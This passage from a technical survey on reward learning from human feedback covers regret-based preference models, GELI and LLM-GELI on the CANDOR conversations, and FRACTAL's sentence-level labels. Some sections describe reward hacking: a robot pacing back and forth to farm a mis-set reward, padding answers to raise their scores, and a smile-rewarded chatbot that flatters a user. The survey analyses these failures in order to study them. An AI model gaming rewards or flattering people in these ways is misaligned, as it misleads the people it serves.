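In the maze, the learned weights rose sharply at important moments, such as when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. But the agent receives the rewards r̂ₜ without the weights. Suppose a judge compares clips by their best moments, and the model puts all its weight on those moments. A clip with rewards of 0, 0 and 1 then ties with a clip with rewards of 1, 1 and 1. The agent, however, gets a total reward of 1 for behaving as in the first clip and 3 for behaving as in the second, so it learns to repeat good steps needlessly. Kim and colleagues leave the use of the weights in training the agent to future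 work.

### Hindsight PRIOR: credit for predictive steps

When many step rewards explain the same choices, Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, favour those that give more credit to important steps. They estimate importance without asking the judge. A transformer learns to predict what happens next in the environment, and the attention it pays to each step becomes that step's share αₜ. The method then computes a target for each step,

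target for step t = αₜ · (r̂₁ + … + r̂ₙ)

and adds the squared distance between rewards and targets to the Bradley-Terry loss. If the model currently predicts a total of 6 for a three-step clip, and the shares are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the targets are 0.6, 0.6 and 4.8.

The method assumes that the steps most useful for predicting the future are also the ones people notice when judging. This seems reasonable for a robot lining up for a jump. But each step's share of the clip's total is never negative, so every target has the same sign as the total. A near miss in an otherwise excellent drive therefore gets a positive target, which is large if the near miss helps predict what follows. Training on the comparisons has to correct this.

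On two sets of simulated robot tasks, agents trained with Hindsight PRIOR earned on average 20% and 15% more reward than those trained with earlier methods. On one set, the method reached a success rate of 80% with as little as half the feedback. These gains show that the extra term helps when data is scarce, but the preferences came from simulated judges that added up hand-written rewards, so we can't tell from them whether the term identifies the moments that sway people.

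### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

Suppose a robot is ten steps from its goal and every step gives a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another, two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the additive model predicts that people will choose between the clips at random, although most would surely prefer the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. They call this departure regret. In the analysis of learning speed, regret meant the reward lost over a whole training run, but here it belongs to a single clip. If actions have certain outcomes, it is

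regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

where V*(s) is the return that the best policy would earn from state s onwards. For the clip in which the robot approaches the goal, regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. For the other it is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. With negative regret in place of the sums, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

If outcomes depend on chance, the model uses the average result of each action instead of the actual one, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

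The regret theory still assumes that people judge a clip by adding up a value for each step, but changes that value to the amount by which the step's action falls short of the best action in that state. This amount depends only on the current state and action, so the theory can't represent a judge who follows the peak-end rule, or one for whom a second good step counts less than the first.

Knox and colleagues tested the theory with a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. They taught participants the rewards as amounts of money: $50 for reaching the destination, −$50 for hitting a sheep, and small costs for driving. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The researchers knew the rewards, so they could calculate the sum and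 the regret of every route.

Regret predicted the judgements better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for sums and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that people's actual answers were given probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither theory predicts individual answers well. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because participants could also call two routes equally good, and the loss on such an answer is at least 0.69 under either theory. Pairs with the same difference in sums provide more direct evidence. Among these, people still tended to prefer the route that did more to improve the van's position, with a correlation of about 0.3.

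The researchers also trained reward models on the judgements. With between 18 and 90 judgements, the model based on regret led to near-optimal driving more often than the additive model did. With 180 or more, both models always did. These results include a second batch of comparisons that the researchers collected specifically to improve the additive model. Without that batch, the additive model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

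Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based choices are always enough to determine which policies are best, while unlimited choices based on sums may not be. Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 points and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. In both cases, a judge who compares sums without error prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so you can't tell from the choices whether the agent should gamble. A judge who compares regret prefers the gamble, whether it wins or loses, if the prize is 11, and prefers playing safe if it is 9.

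The theory requires judges to recognise good decisions, which can be difficult. The delivery game was designed to make the best route hard to find, and regret still predicted the answers better. But someone who knows little about flying may be unable to tell whether a pilot made the best choice, and may have to judge by what happened in the clip.

### What happens if the reward model assumes the wrong theory

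If people compare clips by regret but the reward model is fitted as if they compared summed rewards, it learns scores for how good each decision was, and these are then used as rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) found that this is often harmless. The correct scores are 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any other, so an agent that maximises their sum always takes the best action. In tests on 100 small environments, agents also learned faster from these scores than from the true rewards, because each score shows immediately whether an action was good. This may explain why reward models fitted this way have worked so well.

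The danger is the constant that comparisons can't determine. In the example of the robot and its goal, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2, so walking one step away and back scores −2. Suppose the reward model adds 1.5 to every step. It still correctly predicts every choice between clips of equal length, but the same detour now scores 1. The robot can collect points forever by pacing back and forth without ever reaching the goal. A negative constant can have the opposite effect, as can the lower rewards learned from a strict judge.

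The 2023 paper compares using the scores as rewards to add up over an episode with using them as a direct guide to the best action in each state. In 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, with simulated judges that compared regret, the two methods differed in performance only 75 times. In 73 of those, the researchers correctly predicted which method would do better from whether the best loop, a path that returns to its starting point, had a total score above or below 0.

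A partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the episode has ended, with a fixed reward of 0 for the extra steps. This moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by not letting episodes vary in length. For example, when a robot fell over, the episode continued with a penalty.

### Asking what decided the choice

A judge can also explain a choice. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, let people write down why they preferred a clip, and use the explanation to find the moments that mattered:

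1. A person chooses between two videos and may add a reason, such as that the robot kept away from people and moved slowly.
2. GPT-4 matches the reason to a list of features, in this case distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed. For each feature mentioned, it notes whether the person liked the robot's behaviour and whether the value was high or low.
3. A program searches the preferred clip for the short stretch where that feature was highest or lowest.
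4. The reward model learns from the choice as usual, but training also pushes its rewards up in stretches the person liked and down in stretches the person disliked.

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. An explanation that mentions one feature picks out one of 12 possibilities (three features, liked or disliked, high or low), which could add as much as 3.6 bits. An explanation also helps with credit assignment, because it can identify a bad moment in a good clip. In one example, the person preferred a clip but complained that the robot had come too close to a group of people.

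In simulations on two robot tasks, PREDILECT learned faster with 200 comparisons than the standard method with 400. Holk and colleagues then recruited people online to compare videos of a robot moving among three pedestrians. For each method, 20 participants compared 20 pairs each, for a total of 400 comparisons. The robot trained on choices and explanations reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained on choices alone.

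Participants who had a preference explained it in 61% of cases. GPT-4 agreed with a human reader 86% of the time about which feature the participant mentioned, 77% about whether the participant liked it, and 80% about whether it was high or low. More worryingly, participants hadn't mentioned about 12% of the features GPT-4 reported. Newer models would probably do better.

The study measures the gain per comparison, but writing a reason takes time, and the methods aren't compared for equal amounts of human time. The list of features also limits what the method can learn. If a participant objects to the robot's noise, which isn't on the list, the method can use only the choice. Participants also didn't mark the decisive moment themselves. The program assumed it was the most extreme moment, which suits a near collision better than a robot that hesitates at the wrong time.

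### Training the judge to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead try to make people compare clips the way the reward model assumes. They tested three interventions in the delivery game, each with one version for sums and another for regret. Some participants saw each route's sum or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate it and practised with feedback. For a third group, the researchers changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for sums or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

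The table shows whether people's choices moved towards the intended theory, compared with a control group, and whether the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving more often.

| Intervention | Intended theory | Choices fit better? | Better driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Sum | Yes | Yes |
| Show the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Sum | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
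| Training, then a different game | Sum | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | No | Yes |
| New question | Sum | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | No clear change | Yes |

Showing judges the number is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Training the judges is more practical, but the third row of the table shows that a better fit doesn't guarantee a better agent. People who had learned to compare sums did so more consistently, yet the reward model learned less from their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this is because sums can't determine the best policy.

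Training people to use regret didn't carry over to a different game with a spaceship, perhaps because calculating regret was tiring. There was also less room for improvement, because even untrained people's choices in that game fitted regret better than the choices of people trained to use sums fitted sums.

The wording of the question can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up, including any luck. Instead, the clearest effect was to move their choices towards ones based on regret, which ignores luck.

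Except in the first intervention, each group had only nine or ten people. Everyone had learned the game's rewards beforehand, so the researchers could check that the interventions had changed how people expressed a known goal and not the goal itself. Nobody can check this when judges rely on their own values. A rater who refuses to trade off a near miss against minutes of comfortable driving could learn to add the two up, and the designer would lose a preference that may have been worth keeping.

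Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest it may be useful to ask judges about both outcomes and decisions, and to collect the answers separately. In a lottery, for example, answers about outcomes show that winning is better than losing, and answers about decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

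## One rating for a half-hour conversation

The clips that people compared in the robot experiments lasted only seconds, but a conversation can last half an hour, and the person who rates it has usually taken part in it. Lee and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings of whole conversations with a method called GELI. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) later introduced LLM-GELI, which uses a language model to divide each rating among the turns. Both methods use the same recordings.

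### The CANDOR recordings

*The CANDOR corpus* (Reece, Cooney and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,656 video calls between strangers in the United States. The researchers asked each pair to talk for at least 25 minutes, as if the two had just met at a social event. Afterwards, both participants rated how positive or negative they had felt.

The 1,656 conversations average 159 turns each, or about 264,000 turns in total. Even if both participants' ratings count separately, there is only one rating for every 80 turns. Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on even fewer ratings. They used 500 conversations to train it, 50 to test it, and another 600 to train the chatbot.

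A simulator's program defines what a step is, but in a conversation the researcher has to decide, and that choice can change what the data seem to show. The figure of 159 comes from a program that lets a speaker finish a sentence before it starts a new turn. A simpler program, which starts a new turn whenever the other person makes a sound, even "mhm", finds 441 turns per call. When Reece and colleagues used the first program, they found that people who took longer turns enjoyed the conversation more. They did not find this with the simpler program.

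Most ratings are also high. On Lee and colleagues' 0-to-100 scale, 77% of ratings are 70 or above and only 2% are below 50. At that rate, 500 ratings would include about 11 below 50, which is little evidence about what makes a conversation bad.

### Adding the listener's face

GELI's reward model reads the text of the conversation so far and gives the next utterance a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). It learns from two losses. The first is the familiar least-squares loss, averaged over conversations:

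L_GE = ( R − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) )²

where R is the participant's rating. Lee and colleagues estimate the sum from a sample of turns, as in RRD. The second loss is an average over turns:

L_LI = ( f − r(sₜ, aₜ) )²

where f is 1 if an image classifier finds a happy expression on the listener's face and 0 otherwise. Training minimises λ · L_GE + (1 − λ) · L_LI, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the balance.

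The listener's facial expressions help choose between splits that fit the rating equally well. Suppose a conversation has four turns and a rating of 2, and the listener smiles after the first and last turns. Rewards of ½ for every turn and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 both add up to 2, so the first loss doesn't distinguish them. The second loss favours 1, 0, 0 and 1.

The next table shows how close the sums of the predicted rewards were to the ratings. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

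| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the mean rating | 245 | 15.7 |
| RRD, 32 turns per sample | 172 | 13.1 |
| RRD, 160 turns per sample | 188 | 13.7 |
| RUDDER | 286 | 16.9 |
| IRCR | 394 | 19.9 |
| Faces only | 1,546 | 39.3 |
| GELI (RRD and faces) | 177 | 13.3 |

RRD and GELI explain between 23% and 30% of the variation in ratings. There were only 50 test conversations, so we can't conclude much from the small differences between them. Two established methods, RUDDER and IRCR, did worse than predicting the mean rating every time. This is unsurprising for IRCR, whose rewards don't have to add up to the total. It is a more serious failure for RUDDER, because its rewards come from a network trained to predict the total.

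The huge error for faces alone may be largely due to scale. The classifier found happiness about 40% of the time. If every happy reaction is worth 1 point, the sum is about 64 over all 159 turns, or 32 over one speaker's 80 turns, while the average rating is close to 80. Multiplying the rewards by a constant to correct the scale would show how much of the error remains.

### A good fit and a bad chatbot

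Lee and colleagues then used the reward models to train Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The reward models need only text, so this training doesn't require images of anyone's face. Each reply receives its own reward, minus a penalty if the chatbot becomes too different from the original model.

The researchers recruited 300 crowd workers to test the results. The workers read part of a conversation and several possible next replies, without knowing where each reply came from. For each of eight criteria, they marked every reply that met it. The table lists five of the criteria and the percentage of replies that met each one.

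| Source of reply | Likely to make the user feel positive | Would talk to it again | Interesting | Specific | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the recording | 16 | 17 | 17 | 83 | 85 |
| Llama 2, no further training | 27 | 28 | 24 | 77 | 80 |
| Trained with RRD | 16 | 11 | 18 | 69 | 69 |
| Trained with faces only | 25 | 26 | 19 | 68 | 90 |
| Trained with GELI | 44 | 42 | 38 | 80 | 81 |

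RRD fit the ratings best, yet training with it made the chatbot worse on all eight criteria. One reply began "Absolutely, I, like, totally get it" and continued with more filler words. A close fit to the ratings of whole conversations evidently doesn't guarantee useful scores for single turns.

Part of the reason may be that RRD tends to split the rating evenly, whereas a conversation, unlike a robot's run, may depend on a few remarks. The variance of RRD's rewards was 0.023, compared with 0.078 for GELI. If nearly all replies get about the same reward, small accidental differences in reward can determine what the chatbot learns, especially because the training procedure rescales the rewards.

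GELI did best on six of the eight criteria. Lee and colleagues also tested the chatbot on SODA, a collection of dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They describe the SODA results as even better, but the gains over the original Llama 2 were mostly smaller. For example, the share of replies likely to make the user feel positive rose by 4 percentage points on SODA and by 18 on CANDOR.

The low marks for the real participants show a weakness of this test. In one example from the later paper, the person's actual reply was "All right." That can be a good reply in the middle of a chat, but it looks poor beside a chatbot's full paragraph. The crowd workers judged single written replies, while the ratings used in training came from people who had just talked for half an hour. A more direct test would have people talk to the chatbot for half an hour and then answer the original survey question.

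Lee and colleagues also trained each reward model and each chatbot only once, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. The variation they report is between three sets of conversations, and it was 12 percentage points for GELI's positivity score.

### What a smile shows

GELI relies on the listener's facial expressions to indicate which remarks contributed to the rating. Lee and colleagues tested part of this assumption by asking people to read a remark and guess whether it would make the listener feel positive. The guesses were somewhat more positive, by 0.087 on average, for remarks that had led to a happy expression, so the expressions partly matched what readers expected to please a listener. The test didn't compare the expressions with how the listeners said they had felt.

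*Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (Munin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) compared people's facial expressions and words in the CANDOR calls with their own ratings of how they had felt. Neither their expressions nor the positivity of their words, measured by counting or weighting emotional words, generally had the expected relationship with the ratings. Positive words were weakly associated with happier faces, with correlations of up to 0.26.

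This is a problem for GELI, though not a decisive one. Munin and colleagues averaged each person's expressions over a whole call and compared different people. Someone who smiles constantly may enjoy a call no more than someone who rarely smiles, but each may still smile more at the remarks they like. The classifier also adds error. Reece and colleagues note that it was trained on images that human labellers often disagreed about, and that nobody had adapted it to video calls.

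Listeners may also smile out of politeness, which is another reason for caution. Reece and colleagues compared participants whose partners rated them among the best conversationalists with those rated among the worst. The best ones looked happy more often while listening, so a smile may show that the listener is good company, whatever the speaker has just said. They also nodded and shook their heads more, which the researchers interpret as engagement, not simple positivity. GELI's reward counts only the happy expressions.

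An agent trained to produce smiles may learn to please people when it should disagree with them. Pointing out a flaw in someone's plan can help them even if it makes them frown. In one sample conversation, a user mentioned getting paid to give opinions on websites, and GELI's chatbot praised this at length, calling it "the key to a happy life". One reply is weak evidence, but rewarding smiles could encourage this kind of flattery. Lee and colleagues warn that models that detect subtle expressions could be used to manipulate people.

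### Asking a language model to divide the rating

GELI's designers had to decide by hand that a happy face is worth 1 and anything else 0. LLM-GELI leaves the interpretation to a language model, o3-mini. It works in three stages:

1. The prompt gives o3-mini the transcript and listener B's rating of the conversation. It asks the model to find the important things speaker A said and give each a positive, negative or zero score. The scores must add up to the rating.
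2. A small reward model learns to predict these scores from the text alone, by least squares.
3. Llama 2 trains on the small model's rewards, as in GELI.

o3-mini is instructed to make the scores add up to the rating, but nothing in the method enforces this. Different sets of scores can also have the same total. If B's rating is 80, o3-mini might give 50 points to a funny story, 40 to a thoughtful question and −10 to an interruption, or it might give 80 to the story and 0 to everything else.

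One version of the method uses only the transcript. The other adds descriptions of the listener's behaviour during each utterance, including pitch, loudness, gaze, nods, smiles and eight facial emotions. A program averages each measurement over the utterance and puts the result into words for o3-mini to read.

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* reports a mean squared error of 25.0 with the transcript alone and 24.3 with the added descriptions, far below the 172 for RRD. Taken at face value, this would mean that the small model can explain 90% of the variation in people's feelings from text alone. There are several reasons to doubt this:

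- The figures for the older methods are identical to those in the GELI paper, although the test set has 40 conversations here and had 50 there. The methods may not have faced the same test.
- Munin and colleagues report that participants answered on a scale from 1 to 9. If the scores from 0 to 100 are simply these answers rescaled, neighbouring answers are at least 11 points apart, and the typical error of 5 points is less than half a step.
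- The prompt tells o3-mini the rating. If the reported error describes its own scores and not the small model's predictions, it shows only that o3-mini can follow an instruction about a sum. The paper's formula refers to the small model, but such a low error would be easier to explain the other way.

For the human evaluation, another 300 crowd workers compared replies in conversations from CANDOR, SODA and ESConv. ESConv contains real conversations in which one person gives another emotional support. The table shows some of the results, again as percentages.

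| Conversations | Criterion | Llama 2 | GELI | LLM-GELI, text only | LLM-GELI, with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANDOR | Likely to make the user feel positive | 22 | 26 | 25 | 23 |
| CANDOR | Would talk to it again | 16 | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| CANDOR | Interesting | 9 | 19 | 18 | 22 |
| CANDOR | Makes sense | 94 | 87 | 94 | 95 |
| ESConv | Likely to make the user feel positive | 17 | 29 | 35 | 36 |
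| ESConv | Would talk to it again | 17 | 31 | 31 | 40 |
| ESConv | Specific | 89 | 85 | 75 | 76 |
| ESConv | Makes sense | 92 | 92 | 83 | 77 |

On CANDOR, LLM-GELI made replies about as appealing as GELI did, and its replies didn't lose sense as GELI's did. GELI still led on three of the nine criteria, including whether people would talk to the chatbot again. The main achievement is that o3-mini did about as well as the handmade rule for interpreting faces.

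The ESConv results are more worrying. The version with behavioural descriptions more than doubled the share of replies likely to make the user feel positive, but the share that made sense fell from 92% to 77%. Someone seeking support in a crisis could be badly served by a reply that feels good but makes less sense.

The second study is also a rough check on the first. GELI's gain in positivity over the original Llama 2 on CANDOR was 18 percentage points in the first study and only 4 in the second. The raw percentages varied even more. On SODA, raters felt an emotional connection to 66% of the original Llama 2's replies in the first study and to 6% in the second. Only comparisons within a study are meaningful. Here too, the researchers trained each model once.

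### Are the turn scores right?

Nobody knows the true score of any turn in CANDOR, so neither paper can directly check how it divides the rating among turns. In one call, speaker A asked whether B had finished college. GELI and the text-only version of LLM-GELI gave the question a neutral or slightly positive score, while the version with behavioural descriptions gave it a clearly negative one. The LLM-GELI paper suggests that B's face or voice may have shown discomfort. That is plausible, but B may also have been distracted or thinking about the answer. A language model can produce a convincing explanation of why somebody felt good or bad whether or not the explanation is true.

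The added descriptions also had only a small effect on the rewards. In the version that used them, rewards were on average 0.012 higher for remarks that led to a happy face than for others, compared with a difference of 0.063 for GELI. Another weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that small changes to the prompt's wording can change the scores considerably.

Asking the participants would be one way to get better evidence. Munin and colleagues also analysed recordings in which people talked about emotional events, then watched themselves and rated how they had felt at every half-second. CANDOR participants could have done the same for a few dozen calls. Their answers would have been subject to the usual biases of memory, but they would have come from the people who gave the ratings.

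### Do the turns add up?

Both methods assume the rating is a sum of turn scores. A sum can fit poorly when the number of turns varies, as in the earlier example of a five-minute and a ten-minute drive with the same score. The reward model can correct for this because its input includes the conversation so far, but it has to learn the correction from a few hundred ratings.

The scale's zero point also matters. If a mediocre conversation is rated 50, o3-mini still has 50 points to distribute among the turns, so dull turns can get positive rewards. This does little harm when a chatbot trains on one reply at a time, because adding a constant to every reply's reward doesn't change which reply is best. But an agent trained on the total reward over a conversation could get more by prolonging it, as with IRCR's rewards.

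Some evidence suggests that the order of turns matters. *Pink noise in dyads' semantic similarity trajectories predicts conversation enjoyment* (O'Nell, Sanchez and Finn, 2026) measured how similar in meaning each turn in the CANDOR calls was to the one before. In some conversations, the speakers stay on a subject for a while, move apart when one introduces something new, and come together again, with shorter shifts nested inside longer ones. People enjoyed conversations slightly more when this pattern was stronger. Shuffling the turns weakened the pattern, so an unordered list of turns can't capture it.

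The pattern had a correlation of only 0.11 with enjoyment, so it accounts for about 1% of the variation. It also added no information once O'Nell and colleagues accounted for a set of simpler measures. GELI and LLM-GELI could represent such effects in principle, because their reward models take the earlier turns as input. Munin and colleagues raise the possibility of a peak-end effect in people's ratings of a long call, which may matter more. Neither GELI paper tests this, although the recordings would allow it.

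### Comparing whole conversations

Chatbot developers usually avoid the problem by collecting preferences on a single reply, which Lambert explains is normally the answer to the last message of a conversation. If people judge the answers at every turn, the conversation usually continues from the one they chose. Whether the person who writes the messages should also judge the answers is an open question, since doing both may encourage the model to flatter.

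Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, argue that such data can't teach a reward model to recognise consistency over several turns, and that having people compare long conversations is too expensive on a large scale. They therefore had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro play both user and assistant in pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, a hidden instruction made every reply worse. They then trained a reward model on 31,000 of these pairs and 73,000 ordinary ones to give each whole conversation a single score.

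They then used the reward model to choose the best of several replies at each of three turns. Gemini preferred the resulting conversations to those produced using a reward model trained without the new pairs. But Gemini also wrote the training pairs, so the test may partly measure agreement with Gemini's preferences. Because every reply in the worse conversation is worse, the pairs don't show how much a single bad reply should count in an otherwise good conversation.

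*InterMT* (2025) uses human preferences on conversations that mix text and images. It tries both comparing replies that follow the same history and modelling preferences over the entire conversation.

Feedback on single turns helps only if it is accurate enough, as the results in *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025) show. Methods that learn from whole conversations improved a recommendation chatbot only a little. Two methods that compared single turns by simulating many continuations made it worse, probably because of noise. The paper's own turn-level method did best and needed the fewest simulated conversations.

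Several papers from 2026 start from a similar problem with a common training method, which runs the same task several times and compares each run's final reward with the group's average. Every turn in a run gets the same credit. If three of four runs succeed, each turn in those three gets a positive score, including mistakes that the agent later repaired. If all four succeed, no turn gets any credit. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) keeps this score and adds credit based on the user's next reaction, an idea close to GELI's use of faces. *MICA* (2026), which concerns emotional support, combines each turn's immediate reward with the rewards that follow it.

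*EIBench* (2026) trains an agent to help users manage their emotions. A simulator updates the user's emotional state after every reply, and the change becomes the reward for that turn, so there is no single rating to divide among the turns. For a real user, a developer would have to estimate those changes from words, voice and face, and the CANDOR results suggest how unreliable such estimates can be.

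## One label for a whole written answer

People who rate a chatbot usually give one judgement on a complete answer, which is quick and cheap. But a single false sentence or wrong calculation step may decide whether the answer is good. Here the answer is the bag, and its instances are sentences, reasoning steps or tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model writes one at a time).

Suppose a judge accepts an answer only if every sentence in it is true. If a true sentence counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the answer's label is the lowest of its sentence labels. The table shows what happens when a model fits the answer labels with an average of sentence scores.

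| Answer of four sentences | Judge's label | Best fit with an average |
|---|---|---|
| All true | 1 | 0.65 |
| Three true, one false | 0 | 0.46 |
| All false | 0 | −0.12 |

The judge rejects both of the last two answers, but the fitted model scores the one with a single false sentence much closer to the good answer than to the bad one. Padding that answer with 16 true sentences raises its score from 0.46 to 0.62, although the false sentence is still there.

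Even with the right rule, a rejection gives a model much less information than an acceptance, because an accepted answer has only true sentences, while a rejected one could have any number of false sentences from one up.

Other judgements of text depend on more than the worst sentence. Angelidis and Lapata (2017), in *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis*, quote a two-star restaurant review that praises the burger, the fries and a "divine" milkshake but complains of a half-hour wait. Their model predicts a sentiment for each part of a review and averages the predictions, using weights from an attention layer. It learns from star ratings of whole reviews, as did an earlier method in *Deep Multi-Instance Transfer Learning* (2014).

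### FRACTAL: a different rule for each task

In *FRACTAL*, Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) let the designer choose how to combine sentence scores into one score for the whole text. They use the maximum for a passage's relevance to a question, because one sentence that answers the question is enough, and the minimum for a summary's faithfulness to its source, because every sentence must be faithful. They also use the minimum for mathematical solutions and the average for preferences between answers. They first posted the method in April 2024.

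The model gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, and training minimises

λ · L_bag + λ₁ · L_source + λ₂ · L_pair

where the three weights add up to 1. L_bag compares the answer's label with the combined sentence scores. Under the minimum rule, the combined score is simply the lowest one. If four sentences score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.95 and the judge rejected the answer, training lowers the third score. That is a guess about which sentence was false, and other answers have to confirm or correct it. Multiplying the scores is a common alternative, but the product shrinks as answers get longer. Twenty sentences that each score 0.95 have a product of only 0.36. On a set of summaries, the minimum separated good sentences from bad ones better than the product did.

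The other two terms add prior information, which costs no human labels. L_source pulls a sentence's score towards its similarity in meaning to the source text or question. L_pair uses the similarity of two sentences as an estimate p of the probability that they deserve the same label. If the model scores them u and v, the loss is

|p − uv| · |p − (1 − u)(1 − v)|

When p = 1, the loss is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. When p = 0, the labels ought to differ, but the loss is 0 either way. The formula favours different labels most strongly at p = ¼, but only an eighth as strongly as it favours matching labels at p = 1. In practice, this term mostly makes similar sentences score alike.

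After training, FRACTAL turns the scores into labels that agree with the judge. In an accepted answer, every sentence gets a 1. In a rejected one, the program rounds each score, and if none rounds to 0, it labels the lowest-scoring sentence 0. A new model then trains on these labels. This step doesn't work for preferences, because they don't show whether either answer is acceptable.

Makhija and colleagues tested the method on six datasets, five of which are in the table. Each score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good sentence above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows FRACTAL's improvement over guessing as a share of the improvement achieved by a model trained on a label for every sentence.

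| Dataset and task | Rule | L_bag alone | FRACTAL | Sentence labels | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSpanQA: sentences that answer a question | Maximum | 0.662 | 0.687 | 0.734 | 80% |
| AquaMuSe: unsupported sentences in summaries | Minimum | 0.747 | 0.815 | 0.878 | 83% |
| WikiCatSum: the same task | Minimum | 0.478 | 0.643 | 0.831 | 43% |
| PRM800K: wrong steps in mathematics | Minimum | 0.562 | 0.593 | 0.652 | 61% |
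| QA-Feedback: irrelevant sentences in answers | Average | 0.511 | 0.537 | 0.652 | 24% |

On the sixth, FiRA, where sentences have relevance grades from 0 to 4, FRACTAL's average error was 0.293, against 0.283 with sentence labels.

According to the paper's summary, FRACTAL reaches up to 93% of the performance of full supervision with around 10% of the labels. That percentage is FRACTAL's score divided by the score under full supervision, which makes the method look better than it is. On PRM800K, pure guessing would reach 77% by the same calculation.

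QA-Feedback is the most relevant dataset for learning from human judges, because it is the only one of the six whose labels are people's overall preferences between answers. FRACTAL did barely better than guessing there, and no better than measuring the similarity between each sentence and the source, which scored 0.535 without any training. One likely reason is that people may prefer an answer because it is more accurate or more complete, while FRACTAL was tested only on identifying irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent sentences. In the summary datasets, the minimum rule always holds because a program made the bad summaries by replacing words or sentences in good ones.

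An appendix allows a fairer comparison of label costs. FRACTAL used between 11% and 22% as many answer labels as there were sentences. A model trained only on a random 20% of the sentence labels matched FRACTAL on PRM800K (0.592), beat it on WikiCatSum (0.773) and QA-Feedback (0.576), and did worse only on MultiSpanQA (0.658). Someone who has to pay for new labels may do better to buy a few sentence labels. FRACTAL is more attractive when the answer labels already exist.

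Makhija and colleagues also used the sentence scores to train language models. In mathematics, the share of correct final answers rose from 18.9% with whole-answer rewards to 24.2% with sentence scores. On QA-Feedback, the answers overlapped slightly more with reference answers (43.2 against 42.8 on a standard measure). But when the language model Claude 3 Opus judged which answer was more relevant, it chose the answer from the model trained on ordinary preferences for 63% of the questions. Makhija and colleagues report this figure in a table but discuss only the overlap.

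### What an unbiased estimate requires

A model can also allow for its uncertainty about which sentence was false. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Universal Unbiased Method for Classification from Aggregate Observations*, train on every possible label of an instance, weighted by its probability given the bag's label. Suppose a model thinks that three sentences are true with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the judge rejects the answer. The probability of at least one false sentence was 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Given the rejection, the probabilities that each sentence is false are

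0.1 / 0.64 = 0.16, 0.2 / 0.64 = 0.31 and 0.5 / 0.64 = 0.78

Most of the blame falls on the third sentence, and some falls on the others. Wei and colleagues proved that, on average, this weighted loss equals the loss a model would have if every instance had a true label. The same method works for any rule that turns instance labels into a bag label.

The proof assumes that the bag's label depends only on the instance labels, and that each instance's label depends only on that instance. Written answers can violate both assumptions. A judge may reject a true answer because it is rude, and a mistake in one step of a calculation often makes the next step wrong. The proof also uses the true probabilities, while in practice the model must use its own estimates, which may be poor early in training.

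For label proportions, Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, have a simpler correction. If a share α of the k instances in a bag is positive, and a share p of all instances is positive, every instance in the bag gets the label

k(α − p) + p

Suppose 80% of all sentences are true. In an answer with nine true sentences out of ten, each sentence gets the label 10 × (0.9 − 0.8) + 0.8 = 1.8. In an answer with seven, each gets −0.2. No sentence could really have either label, but the errors cancel over many bags. The labels are noisy, so a learner needs about k times as much data as with individual labels. The method also assumes that the instances in each bag are independent draws from one population, but sentences in one answer are not independent because they share a topic and an author.

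An older method avoids this assumption. In *∝SVM for Learning with Label Proportions*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2013) treat the instance labels as unknowns. One version of their algorithm alternates between fitting a classifier to its current guesses and changing the guesses to match the known shares. Finding the best solution is computationally hard, so the algorithm starts from several random guesses and keeps the best result.

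### Can weak classifiers add up to a strong one?

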